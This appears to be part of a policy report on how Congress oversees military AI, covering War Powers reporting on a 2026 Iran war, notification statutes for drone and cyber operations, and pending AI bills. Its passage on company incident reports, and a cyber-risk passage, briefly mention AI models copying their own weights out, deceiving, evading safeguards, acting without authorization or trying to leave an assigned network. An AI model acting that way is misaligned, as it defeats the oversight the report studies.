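Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in response to the Vietnam War. Unlike the other notices, its reports have an automatic legal effect. Once the president reports that he has sent forces into hostilities, or misses the deadline for reporting it, a 60-day clock starts. When it runs out, he must withdraw the forces unless Congress has authorized the fighting. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that a safe withdrawal requires it. Presidents usually send the reports, although Ravert (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* that no president has accepted the resolution as constitutional.

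The 2026 war with Iran showed how open the clock is to dispute. The United States and Israel began their strikes on February 28, and President Trump sent his report on March 2, within the reporting deadline. The report by the White House (2026) said only that it was "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" and did not cite the provision that starts the clock. Lawfare suggested that this might preserve "a familiar executive branch dodge," in which a president later argues that he filed the report under a provision that sets no time limit.

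When the 60 days ran out on May 1, Trump instead wrote to Congress that hostilities had terminated. An administration official had already told one of the armed services committees that a ceasefire announced on April 7 paused or stopped the 60-day count. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Kaine, senators replied that the American naval blockade was a hostility in its own right, and that both sides had kept using lethal force. In July, CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026) reported a new notice to Congress. If every ceasefire ends one count and every new round of strikes begins another, a president could fight for years in periods of less than 60 days.

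The deadline did put some pressure on the administration. Around May 1, CBS News reported that a growing number of Republicans wanted it to start winding down the campaign, and that some were working on a bill to authorize the war. But by then Democrats had forced six floor votes to limit the war and lost all of them, according to Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026).

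These reports also contain little that helps Congress judge how the military is fighting. The president must explain why he used force, on what legal authority, and the scope and duration he expects the fighting to have. The March report described Iran's support for terrorism and its military capabilities, but Manes (2026) observed in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* that it did not address why Trump had acted without authorization from Congress. A president could meet every requirement without mentioning AI, even in a war where troops reportedly used language models to help identify targets.

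The 60-day clock never starts for some operations because the executive branch decides they are not "hostilities." In 2011 the Obama administration took this position on its air campaign in Libya. The Justice Department had also argued that Libya was not a war in the constitutional sense, partly because it did not expose American personnel to "significant risk." In November 2025, two months after the first strike on suspected drug boats, the Trump administration said that those strikes were not hostilities either. A 60-day limit would have been expiring at about that time. By November 11 the strikes had killed more than 60 people, according to Ravert.

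If the law applies only when American troops are in danger, it will apply less often as machines replace them, which is a serious problem for overseeing autonomous weapons. Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues make a similar point in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* about drones and cyber operations, which involve few of the "boots on the ground" that some regard as a key trigger. They add that cyber operations on their own have so far fallen below the threshold for hostilities.

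### Drone strikes and section 130f

Ravert estimates that the Obama administration carried out around 500 drone strikes in countries including Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Congress took more interest after a strike in Yemen in September 2011 killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda cleric. Members of the House Judiciary Committee wrote to Obama asking for the legal memos behind the decision, and the administration refused. In March 2013 Senator Rand Paul spoke for 13 hours to hold up John Brennan's confirmation as CIA director. He wanted the administration to say whether it could legally kill a US citizen on American soil.

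That December, Congress enacted section 130f. The first version covered lethal and capture operations outside the United States and outside "a theater of major hostilities," and told the defense secretary only to report them promptly. Congress then amended it several times:

- In 2016 it set the 48-hour deadline and added operations in self-defense and some operations by foreign partners.
- In 2018 it dropped the test of where an operation took place, but exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq.
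- In 2021 it ended that exemption and added operations to rescue captives.

Under the old location test, the executive branch could avoid giving notice by treating a country as a war zone. The amendments closed this gap, but the section still covers only military operations. When the CIA carries out a drone strike as covert action, the intelligence committees receive notice under the covert action statute. The defense committees get periodic briefings on any military personnel and equipment that support such operations.

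The duty to notify Congress now depends on whom the military is trying to kill or capture, and AI could make that hard to determine. Suppose software tracks a known militant and recommends a strike, and a commander approves it. The committees should be told within 48 hours, though the notice need not mention the software. If instead an autonomous drone circles over a road and attacks any vehicle that fits a profile, nobody has chosen a particular person in advance. Pentagon lawyers could then argue that the operation did not target "a specific individual or individuals" and needed no notice.

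The grammar of the section leaves some doubt about this. The words about specific individuals may limit only operations by foreign partners, as they did in the 2016 version. If so, the military would have to report every lethal operation of its own. The Pentagon seems unlikely to read the law that way during a large war, when it would have to notify the committees of thousands of strikes. The self-defense category is also broad as written and could cover an automated system that shoots down incoming drones.

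Section 130f does not list what a notice must contain. The secretary writes the procedures for complying with the section and must tell the defense committees at least 14 days before changing them. The committees could therefore press the secretary to have each notice mention any AI used to help choose the target, without waiting for a new law.

### How cyber operations became "traditional"

Secret cyber operations raised a harder legal question than drone strikes. A secret attack on a foreign network in peacetime might not fit Congress's 1991 description of traditional military activities, in which case it would need a finding.

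In August 2018, the year the Pentagon adopted a more offensive cyber strategy, Congress settled how to classify clandestine military cyber operations. Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, such an operation "shall be considered a traditional military activity." The president or the defense secretary must authorize it. It can be part of a plan for expected hostilities, a defense against cyberattacks, or simply an operation that either official has directed. The section also affirms that the military may operate in cyberspace where no hostilities are taking place.

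The defense secretary can approve a secret cyberattack that would need the president's signature if the CIA carried it out. Notice to Congress comes after the attack and goes to different committees than it would for a CIA operation. The usual practical argument for exempting the military applies to routine cyber defense too, but Congress did not limit this exemption to urgent or minor operations.

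In return, Congress required more reporting. The secretary must brief the defense committees every quarter on all military cyber operations, and sections 395 and 396 require faster notice of some of them. Section 395 covers an operation if, for instance, planners see a medium or high chance that it will provoke political retaliation or be detected when it is meant to stay hidden. The secretary can also report other operations when he considers it appropriate. At first the section covered defensive operations only if they took place outside the Pentagon's own networks and countered an ongoing or imminent threat. Congress removed that limit in 2019.

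The definition still has a gap that matters in the war with Iran. Section 395 applies when the United States is not in hostilities with the target country, or has not publicly acknowledged them. Once the United States was openly fighting Iran, even a very risky cyberattack there apparently no longer required notice under this section. The duty should have returned when Trump declared in May that hostilities had terminated, at least until the strikes resumed in July. His declaration helped him with the War Powers clock, but it would also have strengthened the committees' claim to be told about cyber operations. Notices under section 395 are secret, so the public cannot tell whether the Pentagon reads the law this way.

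Section 396 has no such limit. If the military uses an approved cyber weapon against Iran, it must tell the defense committees within 48 hours, whether or not the two countries are openly at war.

Most of the risk ratings in section 395 are forecasts, and planners may rate an operation using an AI system that attacks networks by itself as low risk because they do not expect the system to do anything unusual. If the system then spreads to a hospital's computers, the section should still apply, because it also covers operations that "result in" medium or high collateral effects. It would not cover a near miss, such as a system that tried to leave its assigned network and failed, though overseers should want to know about that, as engineers would.

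Section 396 comes closest to examining the technology, because it requires the Pentagon to report the results of its legal reviews. But those reviews consider whether a weapon is lawful under international law, not whether it reliably does what its operators intend, and the committees receive only "aggregated results." A tool that finds weaknesses in software but does not exploit them may not count as a weapon. If an AI system writes new attack code during an operation, the lawyers who approved the system will not have seen that code.

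### Secret weapons programs

A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on access than its classification level normally requires. Section 119 has governed congressional oversight of these programs at the Pentagon since 1987. In 1990 Congress barred the Pentagon from starting one until 30 days after notifying the defense committees. Of the duties in the table, this one gives legislators the most time to object in advance.

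The section also called for two yearly reports, one on the cost and progress of existing programs and one justifying new ones. If the secretary decides that including certain information would harm national security, he can leave it out and give it, with his reasons, only to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. At most 12 legislators would receive it, including the leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees on defense. Like the Gang of Eight, they may have trouble judging a technical program without help from others.

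As written, though, the power to withhold details does not cover the first notice or the 30-day wait, so the full committees should at least learn that a program exists. Ordinary members of the intelligence committees had no such assurance about covert action until 2010. It is less clear whether the yearly reports are still required. According to a note in the U.S. Code, a 2016 law set them to end on December 31, 2021, but the text requiring them is still in the Code.

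Section 119 would work best on an autonomous weapon developed in a special access program, because the committees could ask about testing before the program began. The section does not require the Pentagon to volunteer how much autonomy the weapon will have. It also does not cover software acquired outside special access programs, and the military could acquire most commercial language models that way. Even within a special access program, the Pentagon must report a change in classification but not an update that lets a weapon select its own targets.

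### Has the Pentagon complied?

Outsiders can't check the notices required by most of these laws against the operations themselves. For their 2021 article, Hathaway and colleagues interviewed current and former lawyers and staff in Congress and the executive branch. They concluded that only "a few modest gaps" remained in Congress's jurisdiction over military cyber operations, if the executive branch complied.

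They were less positive about what Congress could learn from the notices. In October 2017 fighters in Niger ambushed American and Nigerien troops and killed four Americans. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he had known very little about the American presence there. A former congressional aide told Hathaway and colleagues that the Pentagon had notified Congress, but program by program and under several legal authorities, so nobody could combine the notices into a full account. Congress might learn about a targeting system in similar fragments, with the software described in a budget document and the strikes reported in separate notices.

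The boat strikes provide clearer evidence of noncompliance. A separate law requires the Pentagon to give the defense committees copies of execute orders, which direct forces to carry out an operation, within 15 days of issuing them. On September 23, 2025, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for the orders behind the campaign. "Unfortunately, the Department has not complied with this requirement," they wrote, according to Fox News. They sent another letter on October 6 and released both letters on October 31. Roll Call's *SASC leaders press DOD for legal justification of boat strikes* (2025) noted that the strikes seemed to be getting more frequent.

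In December, Congress tied part of Hegseth's travel budget to handing over unedited video of the boat strikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*. Video and orders can be more useful than a notice because an execute order may limit how forces can use a weapon, and footage may show whether they complied.

Section 1622 of the same defense law requires the executive branch to tell Congress about sensitive programs, operations and activities that become compromised or fail. This duty could be especially valuable for overseeing AI, because committees could learn more about a targeting system from one failed strike than from many notices that strikes took place. But in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) wrote that his administration would carry out the section only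 as far as it was consistent with his constitutional authority to control sensitive national security information.

He also reserved the right to act before giving notice, even when a law requires advance notice, citing "the longstanding understanding of the executive branch" that such duties apply only when notice is feasible and consistent with the president's constitutional authority. The provisions he listed include section 1507, which protects certain teams that look for weaknesses in Pentagon systems during operational tests. The secretary cannot eliminate those teams without first providing a certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

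## What must the Pentagon tell Congress about AI, and what would new bills add?

Each of the last three defense policy laws requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on military AI. The latest, for fiscal 2026, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which promote faster adoption. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the think tank LawAI, describes the main reports and briefings now required.

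| Defense law | What the Pentagon owes Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Yearly through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Written notice of any waiver of the directive | Within 30 days of the waiver |
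| Fiscal 2026, section 1513 | An update on new security rules for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Briefings on a team that will set standards for assessing AI models | Within 30 days of each milestone; the first was the team's creation, due by June 1, 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1534 | A briefing on isolated computing environments for trying out AI | August 1, 2026 |
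| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | A report by a steering committee on the most advanced AI | January 31, 2027 |

None of these duties requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about a new system before using it.

### Changes, waivers and yearly reports

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary for an urgent waiver.

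The directive also requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that this does not require anyone to control the weapon manually. A person can study an area, decide to send the weapon there and then leave it to operate by itself.

If Hegseth loosened the directive, the 2024 law would require the Pentagon to explain the change to the committees within a month, but they would have no chance to object beforehand. The waiver notice is probably the most useful of the three duties that concern the directive, because it tells the committees when the Pentagon has waived the normal review because of an urgent need. It must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must also be unclassified, though the Pentagon can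 add a classified annex, so a committee could publish the main part without a fight over secrets like the one that ended the Pike inquiry.

But officials ask for a waiver only if they think the directive applies. The directive does not cover targeting software that only recommends strikes, so the Pentagon can deploy that software without a waiver and has nothing to report. The yearly report also leaves out this software, since it covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

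It is unclear from public information whether the yearly reports have arrived, since the committees may have received them and kept them secret. But the Pentagon broke a similar duty in 2025, when it failed to hand over its execute orders for the boat strikes, so compliance is not a safe assumption.

### What the fiscal 2026 law added

Section 1535 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop, assess what adversaries might do with it and propose a policy for adopting and limiting it. Its work covers artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

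The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether it had, though they note that the law does not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

Even if it stays on schedule, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due, because the law requires just one meeting every three months. It has no staff or budget of its own. Busy officials may well send subordinates, who can draft a report but cannot settle disagreements between their bosses. The committee will last until the end of 2027, but it does not have to report again after January.

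Section 1533 should eventually produce better information about the AI systems themselves. A team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. The framework is not due until June 2027. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and by then it will have replaced many of the models it uses today.

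A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and the definition leaves out systems that exist only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the user threshold could exclude some of the most powerful models if few people have access to them. The number of users is also a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. The threshold could exclude a targeting tool that one headquarters uses to plan strikes.

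### The Anthropic dispute

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general models. Early in 2026 it had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1.

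Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon made agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their models on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." If the agreements contain no other limits, they rule out only uses that the law forbids. Anthropic had tried and failed to set limits by contract, which left the job to Congress, and Congress had passed few.

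By the summer, Democrats had introduced at least five bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. The sponsors were Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and Senator Chris Coons with Senator Jack Reed. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, Banks and Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill about AI companies.

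| Device | Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | Gillibrand | An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior approves high-risk uses in writing |
| Senior approval | Schiff | Three officials jointly check a weapon's design before formal development |
| Senior approval | Senate NDAA | The reviews in Directive 3000.09 become law |
| Advance notice | Gillibrand | The armed services committees hear 15 days before the first deployment of a category of high-risk AI |
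| Incident reports | Gillibrand; Banks-Gillibrand | AI companies report thefts within 72 hours and worrying model behavior within 7 days |
| Incident repository | Senate NDAA | The Pentagon tracks failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Targeting records | Schiff; Senate NDAA | Weapon systems keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target |
| Vote of Congress | Gillibrand | Congress approves any autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions |

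### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2. It would give the defense secretary 180 days to set up a process for designating "high-consequence" uses of AI. Some uses would qualify automatically, including software that recommends targets for lethal operations, AI for cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, and autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the first two of these.

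Before the military could deploy such a system, a senior official would have to determine in writing that it had been through realistic tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would also have to document how the system might fail, train its operators and write procedures for overriding it. It would have to keep logs good enough for an investigation, and a future congressional inquiry like the Church Committee's would need those logs.

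This approval resembles a presidential finding, but an official well below the president can sign it. Deeks wants the president to sign for high-risk uses. An under secretary has more time than a president to read test results, but if an under secretary signs, the president could more easily blame that official for a disaster.

The notice to Congress would describe the system and its mission, summarize the tests and safeguards, and name the people accountable for its use. A War Powers report contains far less. Fifteen days would give a committee time to ask questions and hold a briefing, though probably not to pass a law.

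In "extraordinary circumstances," the secretary could instead give notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with a statement of the reasons. The covert action statute uses the same phrase for cases in which a president may tell only the Gang of Eight. Gillibrand's exception is much tighter, because all members of both armed services committees would still be entitled to the notice, and a 48-hour deadline leaves little room for the kind of loose reading Charles Cooper gave "timely."

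The trigger is weaker because the secretary must give notice before the first deployment of a "category" of high-consequence AI, not of each system. Pentagon lawyers could argue that target recommendation is one category, so a single notice covers every such tool the military later buys. The Maven Smart System is already in use, so the Pentagon could also say that the first deployment in that category happened long ago. Requiring notice for each system, and again after a major update, would fix this but add paperwork.

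The bill also addresses the inner black box by requiring that the people accountable for a system have the information they need to understand the basis for its significant recommendations, but only "to the extent technically feasible." For a large language model, that might be very little information, so an official could comply in good faith and still be unable to explain a strike.

### Reports from AI companies

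Another part of Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon's contracts with companies that supply frontier models to make those companies report trouble with their models. Intelligence law has no close match for this requirement.

A company would have 72 hours to report, for example, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a model), the poisoning of its training data or an attempt by a foreign adversary to gain access. Theft includes a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior," such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized autonomous action. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress should therefore hear of a theft within ten days of its discovery, and of a deceptive model within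 about two weeks.

Companies often know more about their models' faults than the Pentagon does, so their reports could serve as a fire alarm inside a secret program. But the companies would report to the Pentagon, which would then write the notice that legislators see. The secretary also decides which models count as frontier models, and so has some control over which companies must report.

The October bill from Banks and Gillibrand, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, keeps this idea but leaves out the weapons rules. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would report incidents on the same 72-hour and seven-day schedule, and tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and how they protect those weights. They would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days,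 each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

Banks told Vincent that the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats." Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place." A Republican worried about spies and a Democrat worried about safety could both support these reports, so the bill may be easier to pass than limits on weapons. The $100 million threshold exempts small companies, including any that might supply the model that picks targets.

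### When would Congress have to approve a weapon?

Gillibrand's bill would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. The main one covers supervised systems that protect bases, or vehicles with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks. These systems could engage objects such as missiles and drones, but not people. Other exceptions cover jammers and other non-lethal weapons that act against objects, and the interception of surface-to-air missiles.

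Semi-autonomous weapons are also on the list of exceptions. Thirty days before fielding any system on the list, the secretary would have to certify to the defense committees that it met the bill's conditions on testing, legal review and human judgment. Since semi-autonomous weapons include ordinary homing missiles, the committees could receive certifications for many weapons that raise little concern. Limiting this duty to weapons that choose their own targets would save time for both the Pentagon and the committees.

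For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary could ask Congress for permission. He would have to explain why a system with more human control could not do the job, set limits on where and when the weapon would operate, and provide an opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel that using it would comply with the law of war. He would also have to describe safeguards against "flash wars," in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. A weapon like Israel's Harpy, which searches for radars on its own, would apparently need this permission.

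Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. A member would have to introduce it within 30 days of the request, and if the armed services committee in either chamber had not acted after 20 more days, the resolution would go to that chamber's calendar anyway. In the Senate, the bill limits debate to ten hours and bans amendments, so a minority could not filibuster. The bill does not give House members a similar right to force a vote. Approval would expire after three years, and renewal would require the secretary to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

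The weapon would stay out of service unless both chambers approved it, whereas covert action law lets a president go ahead unless Congress cuts off the money. Whether Congress can constitutionally require such approval is a separate question. The secretary's explanation would be in a classified annex sent to the armed services committees, so most members would have to vote based on what colleagues told them, much as they did on telephone records in 2011.

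The bill also bans using AI to launch nuclear weapons or select their targets, and it bans most AI analysis that tracks or profiles people in the United States. One section lists the nuclear uses among the high-consequence applications that a senior official could approve, but a later section forbids them outright. The contradiction looks like a drafting mistake that a committee would have to fix.

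### Schiff, Kelly, Slotkin and Coons-Reed

Schiff, a California Democrat who once chaired the House intelligence committee, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on June 8. It relies more on command responsibility than on notice. The Pentagon would have to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control," a more demanding phrase than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment."

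But the bill defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That could be a general who never heard of a given strike. The general would find it hard to deny responsibility, but Reagan forgot findings he had signed, which shows that having a person's name on a document does not prove that person thought about the decision.

Schiff's bill would also broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can both select and engage targets on its own. The bill covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, so it would include a drone that finds targets by itself but waits for permission to fire. Many weapons that the Pentagon now treats as semi-autonomous would move into the stricter category.

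His most controversial rule might be the one on lost communications. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operator could not select and engage targets that nobody had chosen. This would rule out an American counterpart to Russia's V2U drone. Armies want such drones because enemies jam radio signals, so a senator who expects heavy jamming in future battles has a serious reason to oppose the rule.

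The HALO Act would also tie weapon designs to the ethical principles and responsible AI strategy that the Pentagon had in force on January 1, 2025, before the Trump administration took office. Its relevant committees include intelligence and judiciary as well as armed services, so a targeting program could come before people who had followed surveillance or intelligence work.

Kelly, Slotkin and the other Democratic sponsors wanted more specific protections against domestic surveillance than Coons and Reed did, according to the Arms Control Association. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. The Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the draft NDAA, along with substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill.

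### The two versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. Its main AI provisions, sections 1647 and 1653, would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while setting conditions on it. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system must give its operators adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is narrower than Gillibrand's because it would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets.

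Putting the directive's review process into law would matter a good deal because a secretary could not then abolish it without a new law. A secretary can rewrite a directive quickly and explain the change to Congress a month later. The repository of incidents would also be valuable because it would include near misses, which the notification law for risky cyber operations leaves out. Congress would benefit from the repository only if committee staff could read the entries.

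The draft would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check all this and to make sure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. How well the testing rule works will therefore depend on appropriators, since an office with a third of its budget could approve systems late or after a shallow review.

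The House bill deals with AI in sections 1502 and 1524. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bill's drafters wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. The phrase "materially influence operational decisions" would cover software like Maven even when a person approves each strike. The two chambers' approaches would fit together reasonably well, because the House text covers more of the software that shapes a decision and the Senate text is more specific about what a system must record.

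### Too loose or too slow?

Supporters of guardrails on military AI want Congress to include them in this year's NDAA. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made that case in October in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which argues that guardrails would hold the Pentagon to its legal and ethical obligations. The NDAA is attractive because Congress passes one every year, while a separate bill from a Democratic senator can wait in committee indefinitely.

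Vague wording is a weak point in both the Senate draft and the fiscal 2026 law. The draft would put into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Arms Control Association notes has never been clearly defined, though it attaches more concrete requirements to the phrase, such as the power to stop an engagement. Basumallik and colleagues also criticize the fiscal 2026 law for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, but they accept that precise standards might soon be out of date. Congress could avoid part of this problem by setting precise requirements for records and deadlines, which go out of date more slowly than performance standards.

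The opposite worry is that oversight will slow the military down while its rivals speed up. In an AI strategy memo on January 9, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins," and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its buying procedures so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Many in Congress share the concern. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology. The fiscal 2026 law directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower AI development when it writes security rules for contractors.

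This objection is strongest against Gillibrand's joint resolution, which could delay a weapon for months, and against Schiff's rule on lost communications. It is much weaker against notices and incident reports. Gillibrand's notice would summarize the tests, legal review and description of failures, which the Pentagon should have finished before deployment anyway. If the notice takes too long, the testing is the cause, and the committees would at least learn which systems had not been tested.

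### Where the bills stand

Last year's defense bill had broad support in both armed services committees, but this year's stalled in the Senate. On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 to end debate on taking up their version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats blocked it because of the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). This also held up AI rules that senior Democrats had written.

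The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said voting for it meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight." House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, the voter identification bill Trump wants, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Disagreements over AI had little to do with either vote.

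As of December 7, neither version of the NDAA had become law. Senators were preparing to release a new text, perhaps that day, in a year-end package with a stopgap funding bill, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026). House Republican leaders preferred to pass the funding bill alone before the December 11 shutdown deadline and consider the NDAA the following week.

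Members may have little time to read whatever AI language survives. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators released last year's compromise on Sunday, December 7, 2025. Trump signed it 11 days later. If Congress does not finish this year's bill before its term ends on January 3, the House and Senate versions will expire, along with the separate bills from Gillibrand, Schiff and the others. Their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

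## Could a finding requirement work for high-risk military AI?

Ashley Deeks, who had recently been a deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, made the most direct proposal for applying covert action law to AI. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), she suggested that the president sign a written "AI Determination" before the government uses a high-risk AI tool for national security. Her 2025 book develops the idea.

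### What the president would sign

The requirement would apply to tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, and to tools that could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations if information about them leaked. Deeks's examples include tools that could start an armed conflict or use physical force on their own, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools that might cause dangerous tensions if an adversary discovered them. She also listed tools that could start a nuclear attack, though in her book she proposes banning those outright.

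The determination would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to conclude that using it is necessary to promote national security, that it would not violate the Constitution or US law, and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The last judgment, which the covert action statute does not require, is a useful addition because an investigator could later compare it with the test results the president had at the time.

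The president would notify certain committees within a short period after signing. Deeks does not specify which committees, how many days, or whether the notice must come before the tool's first use. A covert action finding, by contrast, normally has to reach the committees before the operation starts. Congress could then require the president to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" about the tool, including significant failures and significant changes in its use. This duty matters at least as much as the signature, because officials cannot know at signing how a tool will behave in combat.

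Deeks also suggests a stricter version of the ban on covert action aimed at American politics. The existing ban depends on intent, but hers would also cover uses of high-risk AI with "a high likelihood" of influencing US politics or public opinion, even by accident. Suppose the military fakes a video of a foreign general surrendering, and Americans see it on social media within hours. Under the existing ban, officials could say they meant it only for the general's troops. Under Deeks's wording, that defense would fail if the video was likely to spread from the start. The rule might forbid most convincing fakes about a war that Americans are following.

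Deeks proposes a statute for high-risk uses "not otherwise covered by existing reporting statutes." Pentagon lawyers could argue that this phrase exempts AI used in many lethal operations and in every use of an approved cyber weapon, because the Pentagon already has to report them. Those reports may not mention AI, so the statute should specify that reporting an operation does not replace a determination about the AI used in it.

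### What triggers the requirement?

Congress could base the trigger on capability and cover, for example, any system that can select and engage targets on its own. Engineers can test for that, so there would be less to argue about. But this trigger would miss software that only recommends targets, and it would work poorly for language models because each has so many uses.

A trigger based on use would list activities instead. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), a rival proposal, takes this approach. Congress would forbid certain kinds of AI in "Protected Use Cases" and vote on each exception the president requested. O'Keefe's candidates for protection are mostly domestic, such as criminal investigations and military deployments inside the United States, but the same method could cover targeting. Officials would know in advance which uses were covered,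 though Congress would have to keep the list up to date.

Deeks relies mainly on expected harm, which could cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but the agency that wants the tool would probably make the first estimate of that harm. Vague terms also give presidents a reason to resist. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the 1990 covert action bill over its clause on requests to foreign governments, even though, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the chairmen of both intelligence committees had already assured him by letter that preliminary contacts would not count as requests. Congress should therefore put any such limits in the bill's text. A sensible compromise would be to list a few uses that always need a determination and apply Deeks's harm test to everything else.

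### What does each signature approve?

A covert action finding approves an operation. Approving each operation that uses AI would be unworkable in a large war, when the military may strike hundreds of targets a day with the help of the same software. If a finding instead approved a whole category of AI, one signature could cover too much, as with the notices in Gillibrand's bill.

Deeks would have the president approve each tool, which is a reasonable middle course. But the boundaries of a tool are not always obvious. For example, the military has used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with another company's language model. O'Keefe would have each approval specify who may operate a system, for what purposes, and which modifications the agency may make. Congress could require determinations to specify the same things. Approval of software that ranks missile launchers as targets would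 then not authorize the military to rank people.

### Who signs, and when?

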